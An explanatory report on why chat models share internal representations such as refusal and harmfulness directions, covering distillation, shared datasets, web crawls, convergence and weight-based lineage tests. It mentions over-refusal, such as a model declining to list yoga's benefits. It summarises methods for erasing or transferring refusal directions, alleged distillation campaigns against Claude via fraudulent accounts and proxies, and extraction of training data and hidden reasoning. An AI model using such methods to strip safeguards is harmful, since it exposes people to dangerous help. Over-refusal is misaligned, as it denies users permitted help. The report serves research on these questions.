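# Distillation and shared training data as causes of internal similarity between chat models

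## Internal similarity and the explanations offered for it

Chat models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, are language models trained to hold a conversation and follow instructions. To produce a reply, a chat model computes many long lists of numbers, and researchers with access to these numbers study them to learn how the model represents concepts. Models from different companies often represent the same concept in much the same way, including concepts that matter for safety, such as whether a request is harmful. Part of the similarity may come from developers building on each other's models, training on each other's outputs and downloading the same data. Another possible cause is that any capable model trained on human language develops roughly the same representations.

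Refusal is the clearest case of internal similarity. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined 13 open chat models from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3. In every model, the same method found a single direction in the activations that controls refusal. Erasing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. The models also resemble each other in finer detail. *HARC* (2026) reports that the directions for "this request is harmful" and "refuse" are distinct and diverge in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and that the same general structure recurs in five model families.

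The cause of the similarity matters because outsiders can study the internals of only some models. If the similarity comes from lineage, a finding about one model carries over to its relatives but perhaps not to a model built independently. If it comes from convergence, the finding has a fair chance of holding for models whose internals nobody has studied yet.

### Activations, layers and directions

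A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. Inside the model, each token is represented by a list of numbers called activations. The model has a stack of layers, and each layer adds to these numbers and passes the result to the next. The model's internal representation of an input at a given layer is the full list of activations at that layer.

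One can picture each list of activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line through that space along which some concept varies. To find the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model, averaged the activations for each group, and took the difference, *r* = *μ*(harmful) − *μ*(harmless). They did this at every layer and every token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply, then kept the vector that best switched refusal on and off.

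Two models' directions cannot be compared number by number, because the lists may differ in length and numbers in the same position have no special relation. Saying that two models represent refusal in "corresponding" directions therefore requires a map between their spaces. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained such maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using about a thousand example conversations. They then used the maps to transfer a vector that suppresses refusal from one model to another, which worked better than with any earlier mapping method they tried. The correspondence is still far from exact. A detector of false answers transferred the same way scored between 0.66 and 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the maps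 were consistently worse for pairs that included Gemma.

Another approach skips the map and compares how each model arranges a set of concepts relative to one another. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) applies this to emotions, correlating one model's table of distances between them with another's. The highest correlation, 0.92, was between two Llama models of different sizes, but unrelated models were not far behind. Pairs of chat models that included Mistral 7B or Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.84, while pairs with a small Gemma 3 model averaged 0.58.

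### From web text to chat model

Developers build a chat model in two broad phases. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over a very large corpus, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the research institute Ai2 took through the second phase, answers in two sentences and stops.

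That second phase is post-training. It usually begins with instruction data, which are prompts with good answers to imitate. Preference data come next, and each example contains two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Developers use these to train the model to give answers people like, and this is one of the stages where a model can learn to refuse requests. Many also add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics.

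Post-training data often comes from another model. Training a student model on a teacher's outputs in this way is called distillation. It takes three forms, which differ in how much information about the teacher the student receives.

In hard-label distillation, the student learns only by reproducing answers the teacher writes. In soft-label distillation, the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives "sorry" 60 per cent and "sure" 30 per cent, the student learns both numbers instead of only the word that came up. At each position the student's penalty is −Σ *q*(*k*) log *p*(*k*), where *q*(*k*) is the teacher's probability for token *k*, *p*(*k*) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. On-policy distillation, the setting of the experiments in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), also uses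 the teacher's probabilities, but the student writes the text and the teacher scores it token by token, so the student gets corrections on its own mistakes.

Distillation between competing companies usually uses hard labels, for practical reasons. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes that many closed models do not expose their token probabilities to customers. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) notes that running a top model continuously alongside the student's training is too expensive for most. Methods that compare probabilities token by token also often require teacher and student to split text into the same tokens, which rival firms' models seldom do. Soft-label and on-policy distillation are therefore easier inside one company, or with a teacher whose weights are public.

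### Five possible causes

If researchers find matching directions for harmfulness and refusal in chat models released by two companies, the match could come from shared weights, a shared teacher model, shared post-training datasets, overlapping web crawls, or convergent learning.

Plover's developer may have started from Heron's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and trained them further. Companies do this openly. Lambert records that Cursor, which makes a code editor, fine-tuned its Composer 2.5 from another company's model, Kimi K2.5. If Plover was built this way, it would inherit Heron's coordinates, and a direction from Heron might work in Plover without translation. But the further training might also have moved the direction. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared base models with the chat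 models trained from them and found the harm direction between 17 and 39 degrees from its original position in three families, but 73 degrees in Gemma 3.

In the shared-teacher case, the companies behind Heron and Plover both pay for access to a third model, Kestrel, and fine-tune on its answers. The companies need not know of each other. Heron and Plover then refuse the same borderline requests in similar words. Each model has to distinguish the requests Kestrel refused from those it answered, so the two could develop similar internal directions for that distinction. It is uncertain whether text alone transfers that much of a teacher's internal structure. Lambert writes that developers of open models routinely distil training data from closed ones.

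The two companies may also have downloaded the same post-training dataset. A handful of public collections are used often, such as Stanford's Alpaca, with 52,000 prompts, and the preference dataset UltraFeedback. If the labels in one of them favour refusing questions about drugs and the collection contains nothing on tax fraud, Heron and Plover would share both the caution about drugs and the lack of training on tax fraud. This cause overlaps with the previous one, because a model often wrote the answers or chose the labels. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more and one from a strong model less than a cent, so models trained on the same dataset tend to share a teacher too.

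There is some behavioural evidence that post-training gives model families distinctive traits. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama models refused harmless prompts at similar rates across generations (6.6 per cent for Llama 2 7B, 8.6 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B), while the rates for Qwen models stayed low. With so few generations per family, the difference was not statistically significant.

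Overlapping web crawls are the hardest of these causes to avoid. Common Crawl, a small nonprofit, has collected web pages since 2008 and offers the archive for free. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) put the archive at more than 9.5 petabytes and described its importance for generative AI since OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. If Heron and Plover both started from it, they learned from many of the same pages, and an increasing number of those pages came from other models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the errors of AI-text detectors. It estimates that about 24 per cent of crawlable pages held AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, against almost none before 2022, and that the share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since early 2025. Training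 on a crawl can therefore also act as a diluted form of distillation from many teachers at once. How diluted is hard to say, because the estimate includes pages that a model only edited, developers filter crawls before training on them, and AI text is less common on the best-connected sites (about 12 per cent of pages) than on the outermost ones (about 27 per cent).

Finally, the two companies may have shared nothing. People write about poisoning a neighbour differently from how they write about baking a cake, and the replies differ even more, so a model predicts those replies better if it distinguishes the two. Heron and Plover could each have learned that distinction independently, and each company's refusal training could then have built on it. Llorente-Saguer's results fit this account. A direction fitted on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless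 one about 98 per cent of the time, averaged over 12 models from four families, and the results were about as good for base models as for chat models. Refusal training therefore cannot be the only source of the harm direction, although a base model may have learned part of it from AI-written pages.

In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) draw a parallel with convergent evolution, in which photoreceptors evolved several times independently. They argue that systems come to resemble each other where their constraints overlap. For an artificial network, these constraints are its architecture, training data and objective. This kind of convergence does not require the single best representation that, according to the platonic representation hypothesis, every capable model approaches.

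Shared architecture can also make models similar, sometimes to a large degree, without any shared training ancestry. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that companies copied from one another. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864, while trained models scored 0.612. The paper interprets this to mean that transformers start out alike and become less similar with training. The score itself may account for part of the effect, because even two unrelated random matrices get a high CKA when they have enough dimensions, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) explains. Either way, some of the similarity between Heron and Plover could have existed before training.

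A real pair would probably have several of these histories at once.

### Structure and accident

Of the five causes, only overlapping crawls do not fall clearly under one explanation. If Heron and Plover trained on the same human text and agree about harmfulness, they may have learned a structure that they would have found in any large body of human writing. Or they may have learned the same accidents of one source, such as a few much-copied pages that treat a harmless chemical as a poison.

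A thought experiment separates convergence from inheritance. If Plover were trained on a different corpus of the same size and kind, with no documents in common with Heron's, any agreement that remained would be convergence, even though the original pair shared a crawl. Any that disappeared would be inheritance, which belongs with lineage. Evidence that two models share a source is therefore not enough to show that the source caused a particular resemblance.

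Accidents of shared training data are easiest to see when they are mistakes. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that has appeared in scientific papers, and Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to training data. Gizmodo reports that it may have begun when software read straight across two columns of a 1959 article on bacterial cell walls. According to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, the researchers found the phrase in GPT-3 but not in older models, and think it probably came from Common Crawl. ZME Science reports that they also found it in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Because the phrase is meaningless, facts about microscopes cannot explain why two companies' models both produce it. The shared error is in the models' outputs and is not direct evidence about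 their activations.

Shared answers can be evidence of common ancestry even when they are not errors. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the one-word answers of 105 models to prompts such as a request to name a fruit. Because a match on the most popular answer reveals almost nothing about ancestry, it counted only matches on less popular answers and gave rarer ones more weight. For 56 of the 93 models that had a relative in the set, the nearest neighbour was a relative, compared with about 43 expected by chance. The signal is weak, however. After adjustment for each model's general tendency to give unusual answers, none of the 5,460 individual pairs stood out, and the family resemblance appeared only when the pairs were pooled.

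The result of the thought experiment depends on what counts as a corpus "of the same kind". If one English web crawl from 2026 is exchanged for another, much survives, including the modern association of certain drugs with crime. If it is exchanged for a library of nineteenth-century books, that association may vanish, and would then count as accident rather than structure. Nobody can fully carry out the exchange with models at the current scale. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that their training data cannot be completely independent, and uses "independently trained" for models that differ in design, objective and data selection but may still draw on the same sources.

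The same evidence can support either lineage or convergence, depending on how the two are defined. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), related concepts clustered together inside three of four models, but disguised synonyms did so in only one. The paper takes this as a sign that models match more because their training data share statistics about which words appear together than because of a deeper grasp of meaning. But "doctor" appears near "hospital" in practically any large English corpus. Models trained on separate corpora would still agree on that, so this similarity is a shallow sort of convergence.

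AI-written text shifts the border between structure and descent over time. Suppose Kestrel has an odd habit, such as treating all questions about locks as requests for help with burglary. At first the habit is an accident of one model. Once enough websites have published Kestrel's answers, every crawl contains examples of it, and models from two developers with no training documents in common would both pick it up. The exchange test would then classify their agreement as structure, even though the habit came from Kestrel.

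## Records of what released models share in training

Heron, Plover and Kestrel are invented, but the developers of real models leave some record of what they were trained on. A few research groups publish all of their training data. Most companies either release a model's weights with a short description of the data, or sell access to the model and disclose almost nothing about the data. Much of the evidence about these companies comes from competitors who accuse them of copying.

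### Common Crawl and the AI text in it

Companies used to be more open about their web data. OpenAI drew about 60 per cent of GPT-3's training mix from Common Crawl, and Meta drew 67 per cent of the first Llama's. These figures don't measure how many of the same pages both companies kept, because each filtered the archive in its own way.

Suppose two companies each keep a tenth of the archive. If they pick pages at random, about one in ten of the first company's pages will also be in the second company's corpus. If they use the same filter, all of them will. The real figure is somewhere in between, because developers generally remove duplicates, spam and badly extracted text and so tend to throw away the same pages. Few publish enough detail to calculate the overlap.

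The choice of filter also affects how much AI-written text a corpus contains, because most of the growth in such text has been on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites into six tiers by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are. The top tier is a few hundred platforms and institutions, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The two lowest tiers, which include sites such as a local dog-walking service, hold about 70 per cent of pages and account for about 79 per cent of the increase in AI text since December 2021. Adjusting for language, page length and type of domain barely changed the gap between the tiers. AI text is also more common in English than in other languages, and much less common on .gov and .edu sites than on .com.

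A developer who favours well-linked sites will therefore take in less AI text than the web-wide average suggests. A filter that favours fluent, tidy prose might have the opposite effect. The study's detectors separate AI text from human text but do not identify which model wrote it, so the result cannot show which models' habits are spreading.

The amount of AI text in a model's training data also depends on the date of the crawl. The share of pages with AI text grew by about 0.2 percentage points a year up to February 2023, and by 4.6 points a year over the next two years. Arditi and colleagues published their work on refusal in mid-2024, so the 13 models they examined learned mostly from crawls that contained little AI text. AI-written web pages probably explain very little of the similarity found among those models, but they could explain much more of the similarity among models trained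 in 2026.

### Open instruction and preference data

Records are best for post-training, at least among research groups and smaller companies. OpenAI's models had a hand in every public dataset below.

| Dataset | Contents | Models that wrote or scored it | Chat models whose developers declared using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 52,000 instructions with answers | OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | Stanford's Alpaca |
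| ShareGPT | Conversations that users posted online | ChatGPT | Vicuna, OpenChat |
| UltraChat | About 1.5 million dialogues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Zephyr |
| UltraFeedback | Several models' answers to the same prompts, with scores | GPT-4 gave the scores | Zephyr, Tülu 2 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | About 939,000 instruction examples | Several, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, alongside human writers | Tülu 3, OLMo 2 |

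Chat models built on different base models can still share a source of training data. University researchers built Vicuna on Meta's Llama, and Hugging Face built Zephyr on a Mistral model, but both learned to chat from conversations generated by OpenAI's models. If Vicuna and Zephyr represented refusal in the same way, that would be poor evidence that they had converged independently.

Developers can also filter a teacher model's habits out of a dataset. When Hugging Face prepared UltraChat for Zephyr, it removed dialogues in which the assistant said things like "I don't have opinions" in reply to factual questions. Two models whose developers list the same dataset may therefore have been trained on noticeably different versions.

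These datasets are tiny compared with pretraining corpora. Ai2 trained OLMo 2 on 22.4 terabytes of text in the main phase of pretraining, then on 939,000 instruction examples, 378,000 preference examples and 29,900 problems with checkable answers. But refusal training is part of post-training, so these small datasets could affect the refusal direction more than their size suggests.

### Post-training data recovered from open models

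*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to extract some of a model's post-training data. Developers wrap post-training conversations in special markers, such as one that opens the user's turn, which don't appear earlier in training. The researchers gave OLMo 2 13B only the opening markers, and the model generated a question and then answered it.

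They repeated this a million times and searched the real instruction data for the closest match to each result. They measured closeness with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and counted a result as memorised if it scored 0.95 or more. In one case the model reproduced an arithmetic question with the correct answer and the worked solution, changing only the wrong options. That pair had an embedding score of 0.986, but an ordinary comparison of the characters gave 0.699 and would have missed the match. The researchers estimate that character matching undercounts the recoverable data at least tenfold.

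They then fine-tuned the 7B version of OLMo 2 on the recovered text, about 930,000 generated examples, and compared it with a version trained on the original set. The two did about equally well on most tests, but on a test of following precise instructions, the model trained on recovered data scored 0.50 against 0.66. A model trained with reinforcement learning on public maths problems also wrote out some of the problems word for word. This is more surprising, because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, not repeating questions.

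A company that distills from an open model may therefore also be training on part of that model's own training data. If GPT-4o wrote some of the original examples, it becomes an indirect teacher of the new model, even though the company never used GPT-4o. Google's Gemini 2.5 also influenced the model trained in the experiment, because the researchers used it to filter and tidy the recovered examples before training on them.

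The method requires control over the markers, which users of a closed model do not normally have. Checking its results also requires a published dataset. The method makes Qwen2.5 7B produce text that looks like post-training data, but the researchers could not check that text against the real data because Alibaba has not released it.

### Accusations of distillation between companies

The largest claims about shared training data concern models whose training data is unpublished. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the laboratories used proxy services that resell access. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million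 to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic based the attribution on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. For Moonshot, it says the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. The accusations may be true, but outsiders cannot check them because the post describes the evidence without including the logs. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and argued in the same post for export controls on advanced chips.

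OpenAI made similar complaints in a letter to Congress that month. Google also said in February that Chinese companies were harvesting its intellectual property, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the claims to campaigns by seven laboratories based in China and gave counts for five of them.

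| Laboratory and its models | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (GLM) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The figures in the table cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the laboratories by how much they took. Lawfare reports that Anthropic had previously accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That count overlaps with the Alibaba figure in the table, so the two should not be added together.

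Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are about 160 times the number of instruction examples in OLMo 2, though an exchange is not the same as a training example. Anthropic says that most of the exchanges it attributed to Zhipu over one ten-day period were used to clean up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. It says Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure.

The accusation against Alibaba is the most specific about where the data went. Anthropic says Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, then used the results as training data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If that is right, Claude was a hard-label teacher for these models, and researchers should not treat them as independent of Claude. The accusation does not cover the Qwen models that Arditi and colleagues studied, which came out well before the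 alleged campaign.

Anthropic's account also suggests how laboratories could share data without dealing with each other. Some proxy services save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them. SenseTime, one of the seven, allegedly bought such transcripts. Two laboratories that buy from the same reseller could end up with the same post-training examples. MiniMax allegedly set up its own proxy service through a shell company, offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Its users' conversations would have given MiniMax text from both companies' models.

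Comparing models by their answers can mislead researchers if a company passes off another model's replies as its own model's. Anthropic says that Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's replies as Kimi's. It says DeepSeek did the same with selected users of coding tools. Anyone testing Kimi through Moonshot's own service in that period might have been testing Claude, and so could have overestimated how similar the two models are. Researchers who download the weights and compare activations avoid this problem.

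American developers also train on the outputs of other companies' models, often openly. Ai2 used Claude and GPT-4o to write part of the Tülu 3 data. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that some prominent early research on reasoning models relied on Gemini. One example is s1, for which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere fine-tuned a Qwen model on a thousand problems with reasoning written by Gemini. The American company Cursor built Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Moonshot collected Claude's outputs, as Anthropic alleges, and used them to train that version of Kimi, then Composer 2.5 was trained indirectly on them.

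DeepSeek has partly answered the older accusation that it copied OpenAI. In material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model, the company acknowledged that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added them to its pretraining data on purpose. This is consistent with what Visokay and colleagues found about the web. DeepSeek published this material before Anthropic made its accusations, so it does not address them.

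### What the alleged data would teach about refusal

Most of the alleged campaigns targeted coding, reasoning and tool use. A request to repair a database carries little information about whether to help someone poison a neighbour, so even a very large collection of such exchanges might do little to shape a student's harm direction. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to models distilled from it, which is a claim about how those models will behave. Part of this claim is true almost by definition, because some of the safeguards are separate classifiers that screen requests, and these are not in the text that a student learns from.

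According to Anthropic's February post, however, DeepSeek asked Claude to write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its own models to steer away from those subjects. Claude would then have written the evasions for subjects that DeepSeek chose. A student could therefore learn how its teacher declines questions but decline different ones. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria and used the grades as the reward in reinforcement learning. This passes on a teacher's preferences without showing the student any of the teacher's own answers.

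How much this helps the students is disputed. Anthropic reports that, in its own research, distillation brought large gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict models. This dispute is about capability, but a student could gain a lot of skill from a teacher and organise its activations quite differently, or gain little and still pick up some of the teacher's quirks.

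Distillers may now be getting less data from Claude. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reports early evidence that harvested data has fallen by around 90 to 99 per cent. The defences mainly protect Claude's reasoning, which distillers value more than its final answers. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, they limit the movement of reasoning between accounts, use a classifier to block attempts to extract it, and impose penalties such as bans and charges for blocked requests. Anthropic's post also repeats the accusation against Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, which did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

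OpenAI has made similar changes. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover the model's hidden reasoning. They succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. If these figures hold up outside the companies' own tests, laboratories will find it harder to copy how new American models reason. They can still train on the final answers, and models already trained on the earlier data keep whatever they learned from it.

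### Models that name the wrong maker

A model's answers are sometimes a clue to its ancestry. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 of 41 commercial models (26.8 per cent) named the wrong developer. The researchers came across this while using an automated agent to extract system prompts, the hidden instructions that a developer places before a conversation. The 41 included 12 closed models, 23 open models and 6 that members of the public had fine-tuned from other models. For the fine-tuned models, it is not obvious which company should count as the developer.

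The rate was about the same two years earlier. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that seven of 27 models were confused about their identity. In the cases they collected, ByteDance's Seed called itself ChatGPT, and Spark, made by the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it and directed a user to OpenAI's developer pages. iFlytek denied that Spark was ChatGPT under another name, saying that companies train on many of the same public datasets and that some of these contain links to OpenAI.

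Li and colleagues concluded that the confusion came from hallucination, not copying. They reasoned that models which had copied one another would give similar answers, and the confused models' answers differed clearly from those of the models they claimed to be. This is good evidence against relabelling, where a company sells another company's model under its own name, but much weaker evidence against distillation or shared data. A model could learn the sentence "I am ChatGPT" from a few thousand examples and still answer most questions in its own way. iFlytek's defence also describes a shared lineage.

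If a chatbot identifies itself as another model, that is weak evidence that it was distilled from that model. When asked in Chinese, Google's Bard named Baidu as its developer, and it continued to do so when the questioner switched to English. Google had little reason to distil from Baidu's chatbot. More likely, Chinese web pages contained many conversations in which a chatbot introduced itself as Baidu's, and Bard learned its answer from them. GPT-4 also identified itself as GPT-3, an earlier model from the same company. A wrong name is a reason to look for a shared source, but statistical tests that compare large numbers of answers are a better way to find one.

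### The limits of the records

OLMo 2's training data is about as well documented as that of any capable chat model. Ai2 has published the data, so anyone can search it for refusals and see which model wrote them. The search would not show whether those refusals created OLMo 2's refusal direction or only linked the word "sorry" to a distinction the base model had already learned. Finding out would require training the model again without those examples and comparing the activations.

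Existing studies of distillation mostly don't measure whether the student's internal representations move towards the teacher's. For example, Barbero and colleagues compared benchmark scores. OpenAI trained copies of one pretrained student on different kinds of teacher output, some with the teacher's exact reasoning and some without, and tested how much cybersecurity skill each copy gained.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can see who queries their closed models and have published accounts of what they saw, but they have not published the post-training data for their leading models. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT have learned from one another, whether through the web, purchased data or public datasets. If two of them were found to share a refusal direction, outsiders would have no training record to rule out a common source.

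## Tests for shared ancestry in finished models

When records don't show whether two models are related, an outsider has to judge from the finished models. Any comparison of released models depends on knowing this, and the developer's name is a poor guide to it. For example, Miqu, a model that leaked from the French company Mistral, began as Meta's Llama 2 70B, while Meta's own Llama 3.1 70B shows no trace of having started from Llama 2 70B.

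Weight lineage is much easier to test than data lineage. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only a little, and separate training runs almost never produce similar weights, so matching weights are strong evidence of copying. A student trained only on a teacher's answers picks up habits from it, but another model could have the same habits for other reasons.

### Shuffled copies of a model

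Before pretraining, developers set every weight in a model to a random number. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as independent if they started from separate random draws, whatever text they were trained on. To test whether two models are more alike than chance would explain, one could retrain the first many times from new random weights and compare each rerun with the second. That would take too much compute, but a symmetry in the weights provides a substitute that takes much less.

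Each layer of a transformer contains thousands of hidden units, each of which reads the activations, computes one number and writes a result back. Their order is arbitrary, so swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with their connections, doesn't change what the model computes. Ordinary training doesn't depend on the order either. If the two units had started in each other's positions, they would have finished there too. The same training run could therefore equally well have produced a copy of the model with its units shuffled.

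The test has three steps.

1. Measure how similar model A's weights are to model B's, for example by the distance between them.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random and measure again. Repeat this until there are 99 shuffled copies.
3. Count the shuffled copies that are at least as similar to B as the real A is, add one, and divide by 100. The result is the p-value.

If A and B are independent, the real A tends to match B no better than its shuffled copies do, and the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.01 and 1. If B is a fine-tuned version of A, unit 5 in one still corresponds to unit 5 in the other, so every shuffle makes the match worse and the p-value is 0.01.

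A faster version of the test needs no shuffling. It pairs each unit in a layer of A with a unit in B so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall, then checks whether the pairing keeps the original order. For independent models the pairing is random, so the probability that it would look ordered by chance is known in advance. The test can therefore produce p-values far below 0.01, and it combines the results from all layers into one.

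The tests covered 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which make 210 pairs, and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model built by training Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself. The p-values for Llama 2 and the original Llama ranged from 0.25 to 0.98, so the two appear to share no weights, although they have the same name and maker.

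Two models trained on the same dataset did not test positive for shared ancestry. The researchers used the OLMo 7B design for both, but gave them different random starting weights and the data in a different order. Across four checkpoints and four versions of the test, the p-values ranged from 0.027 to 0.93, about what would be expected by chance. However, the models had seen only 18 billion tokens by then, compared with roughly two trillion for Llama 2.

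Someone can hide a model's origin from the basic test by shuffling its hidden units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues built a second version. A hidden unit in a Llama-type model has two sets of input weights, and as far as the researchers can tell, reordering one set without reordering the other in the same way breaks the model. They therefore pair up the units of A and B twice, once using each set of weights, and check whether the two pairings agree. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its scores for the 141 independent pairs spread evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would. It also works across different architectures. The researchers used it to identify the Llama 3.1 8B layers that Meta had cut down to make the layers of Llama 3.2 3B and 1B.

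### Signatures left by training

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares weights without reordering hidden units or running the models. Each layer has a matrix *W*(in) that maps activations to the hidden units and a matrix *W*(out) that maps the results back. The method uses their product, *M* = *W*(out)*W*(in), a square matrix with one row and one column for each number in the activations. Reordering the hidden units leaves *M* unchanged because the product sums the same contributions in a different order.

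Much of *M* looks alike in every trained model. Training concentrates *M* along the diagonal, so a layer acts partly by scaling each activation, usually downwards. This pattern appeared in six families of language models. In small test networks it depended on skip connections, which add each layer's output to the running activations instead of replacing them. Networks without skip connections never developed the pattern, even when they learned the task about as well. This is a modest but clear case of convergence, in which architecture and training produce a common structure without common ancestry.

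A lineage test has to remove that common structure, or all trained transformers will look related. The researchers subtract it, leaving *R* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*)·*I*, where tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal, *d* is the number of rows and *I* is the identity matrix. They treat *R* as one long list of numbers, the layer's signature, and compute the cosine of the angle between the signatures of matching layers in the two models. The average over layers is a score near 1 for closely related models and near 0 for unrelated ones. In small GPT-2 models, the subtraction cut the false similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

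Llama 2 7B's chat version scored 0.995 against the base model, and Vicuna scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further on code, scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models with the same dimensions all scored within 0.0004 of zero. The researchers call a model related if it scores above every independent model they tested, so with seven such models the p-value can be no lower than one in eight. The gap between 0.336 and 0.0004 is stronger evidence of a relationship than that p-value suggests.

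The method needs both sets of weights and two models of the same depth and width. It can't tell parent from child.

### Why distilled students pass as strangers

Both weight tests count a student as unrelated to its teacher if the student learned only from the teacher's outputs. Zhu and colleagues define independence this way. Thakur and Khoury checked it by training three small students from fresh weights to imitate a teacher. The students' average score was 0.002, about the same as the 0.003 for independent models. The distillation was mild, since the students agreed with their teacher's top prediction only 1.4 percentage points more often than before training, but there is no obvious reason why stronger distillation would change a score computed from weights.

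This design suits a licence dispute, where the question is whether someone copied a file, but it can mislead researchers studying why models have similar internals. If Heron and Plover started from different weights but share Kestrel as a teacher, neither test will detect a link between them. A researcher who concluded that the two models were developed independently would mistake similarities they both learned from Kestrel for convergence.

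Comparing activations cannot replace a weight test either. In the same GPT-2 experiments, CKA scored a related pair of models higher than an unrelated pair only 86 per cent of the time.

### Descent judged from outputs

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, propose a test that needs only a model's replies, so it can be used when the weights are private. They send the suspected child and its alleged parent the same short random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", and count how often the two produce the same next token. Because any two competent models agree some of the time, they also measure how often the suspected child agrees with several unrelated control models. They infer descent only if its agreement with the alleged parent is higher than with every control by a statistically significant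 margin.

One test for whether one model descends from another was run on more than 600 models from the sharing site Hugging Face. Of the links it inferred, 90 to 95 per cent were real, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the real links. Its developers warn that models trained on similar data may agree without one descending from the other.

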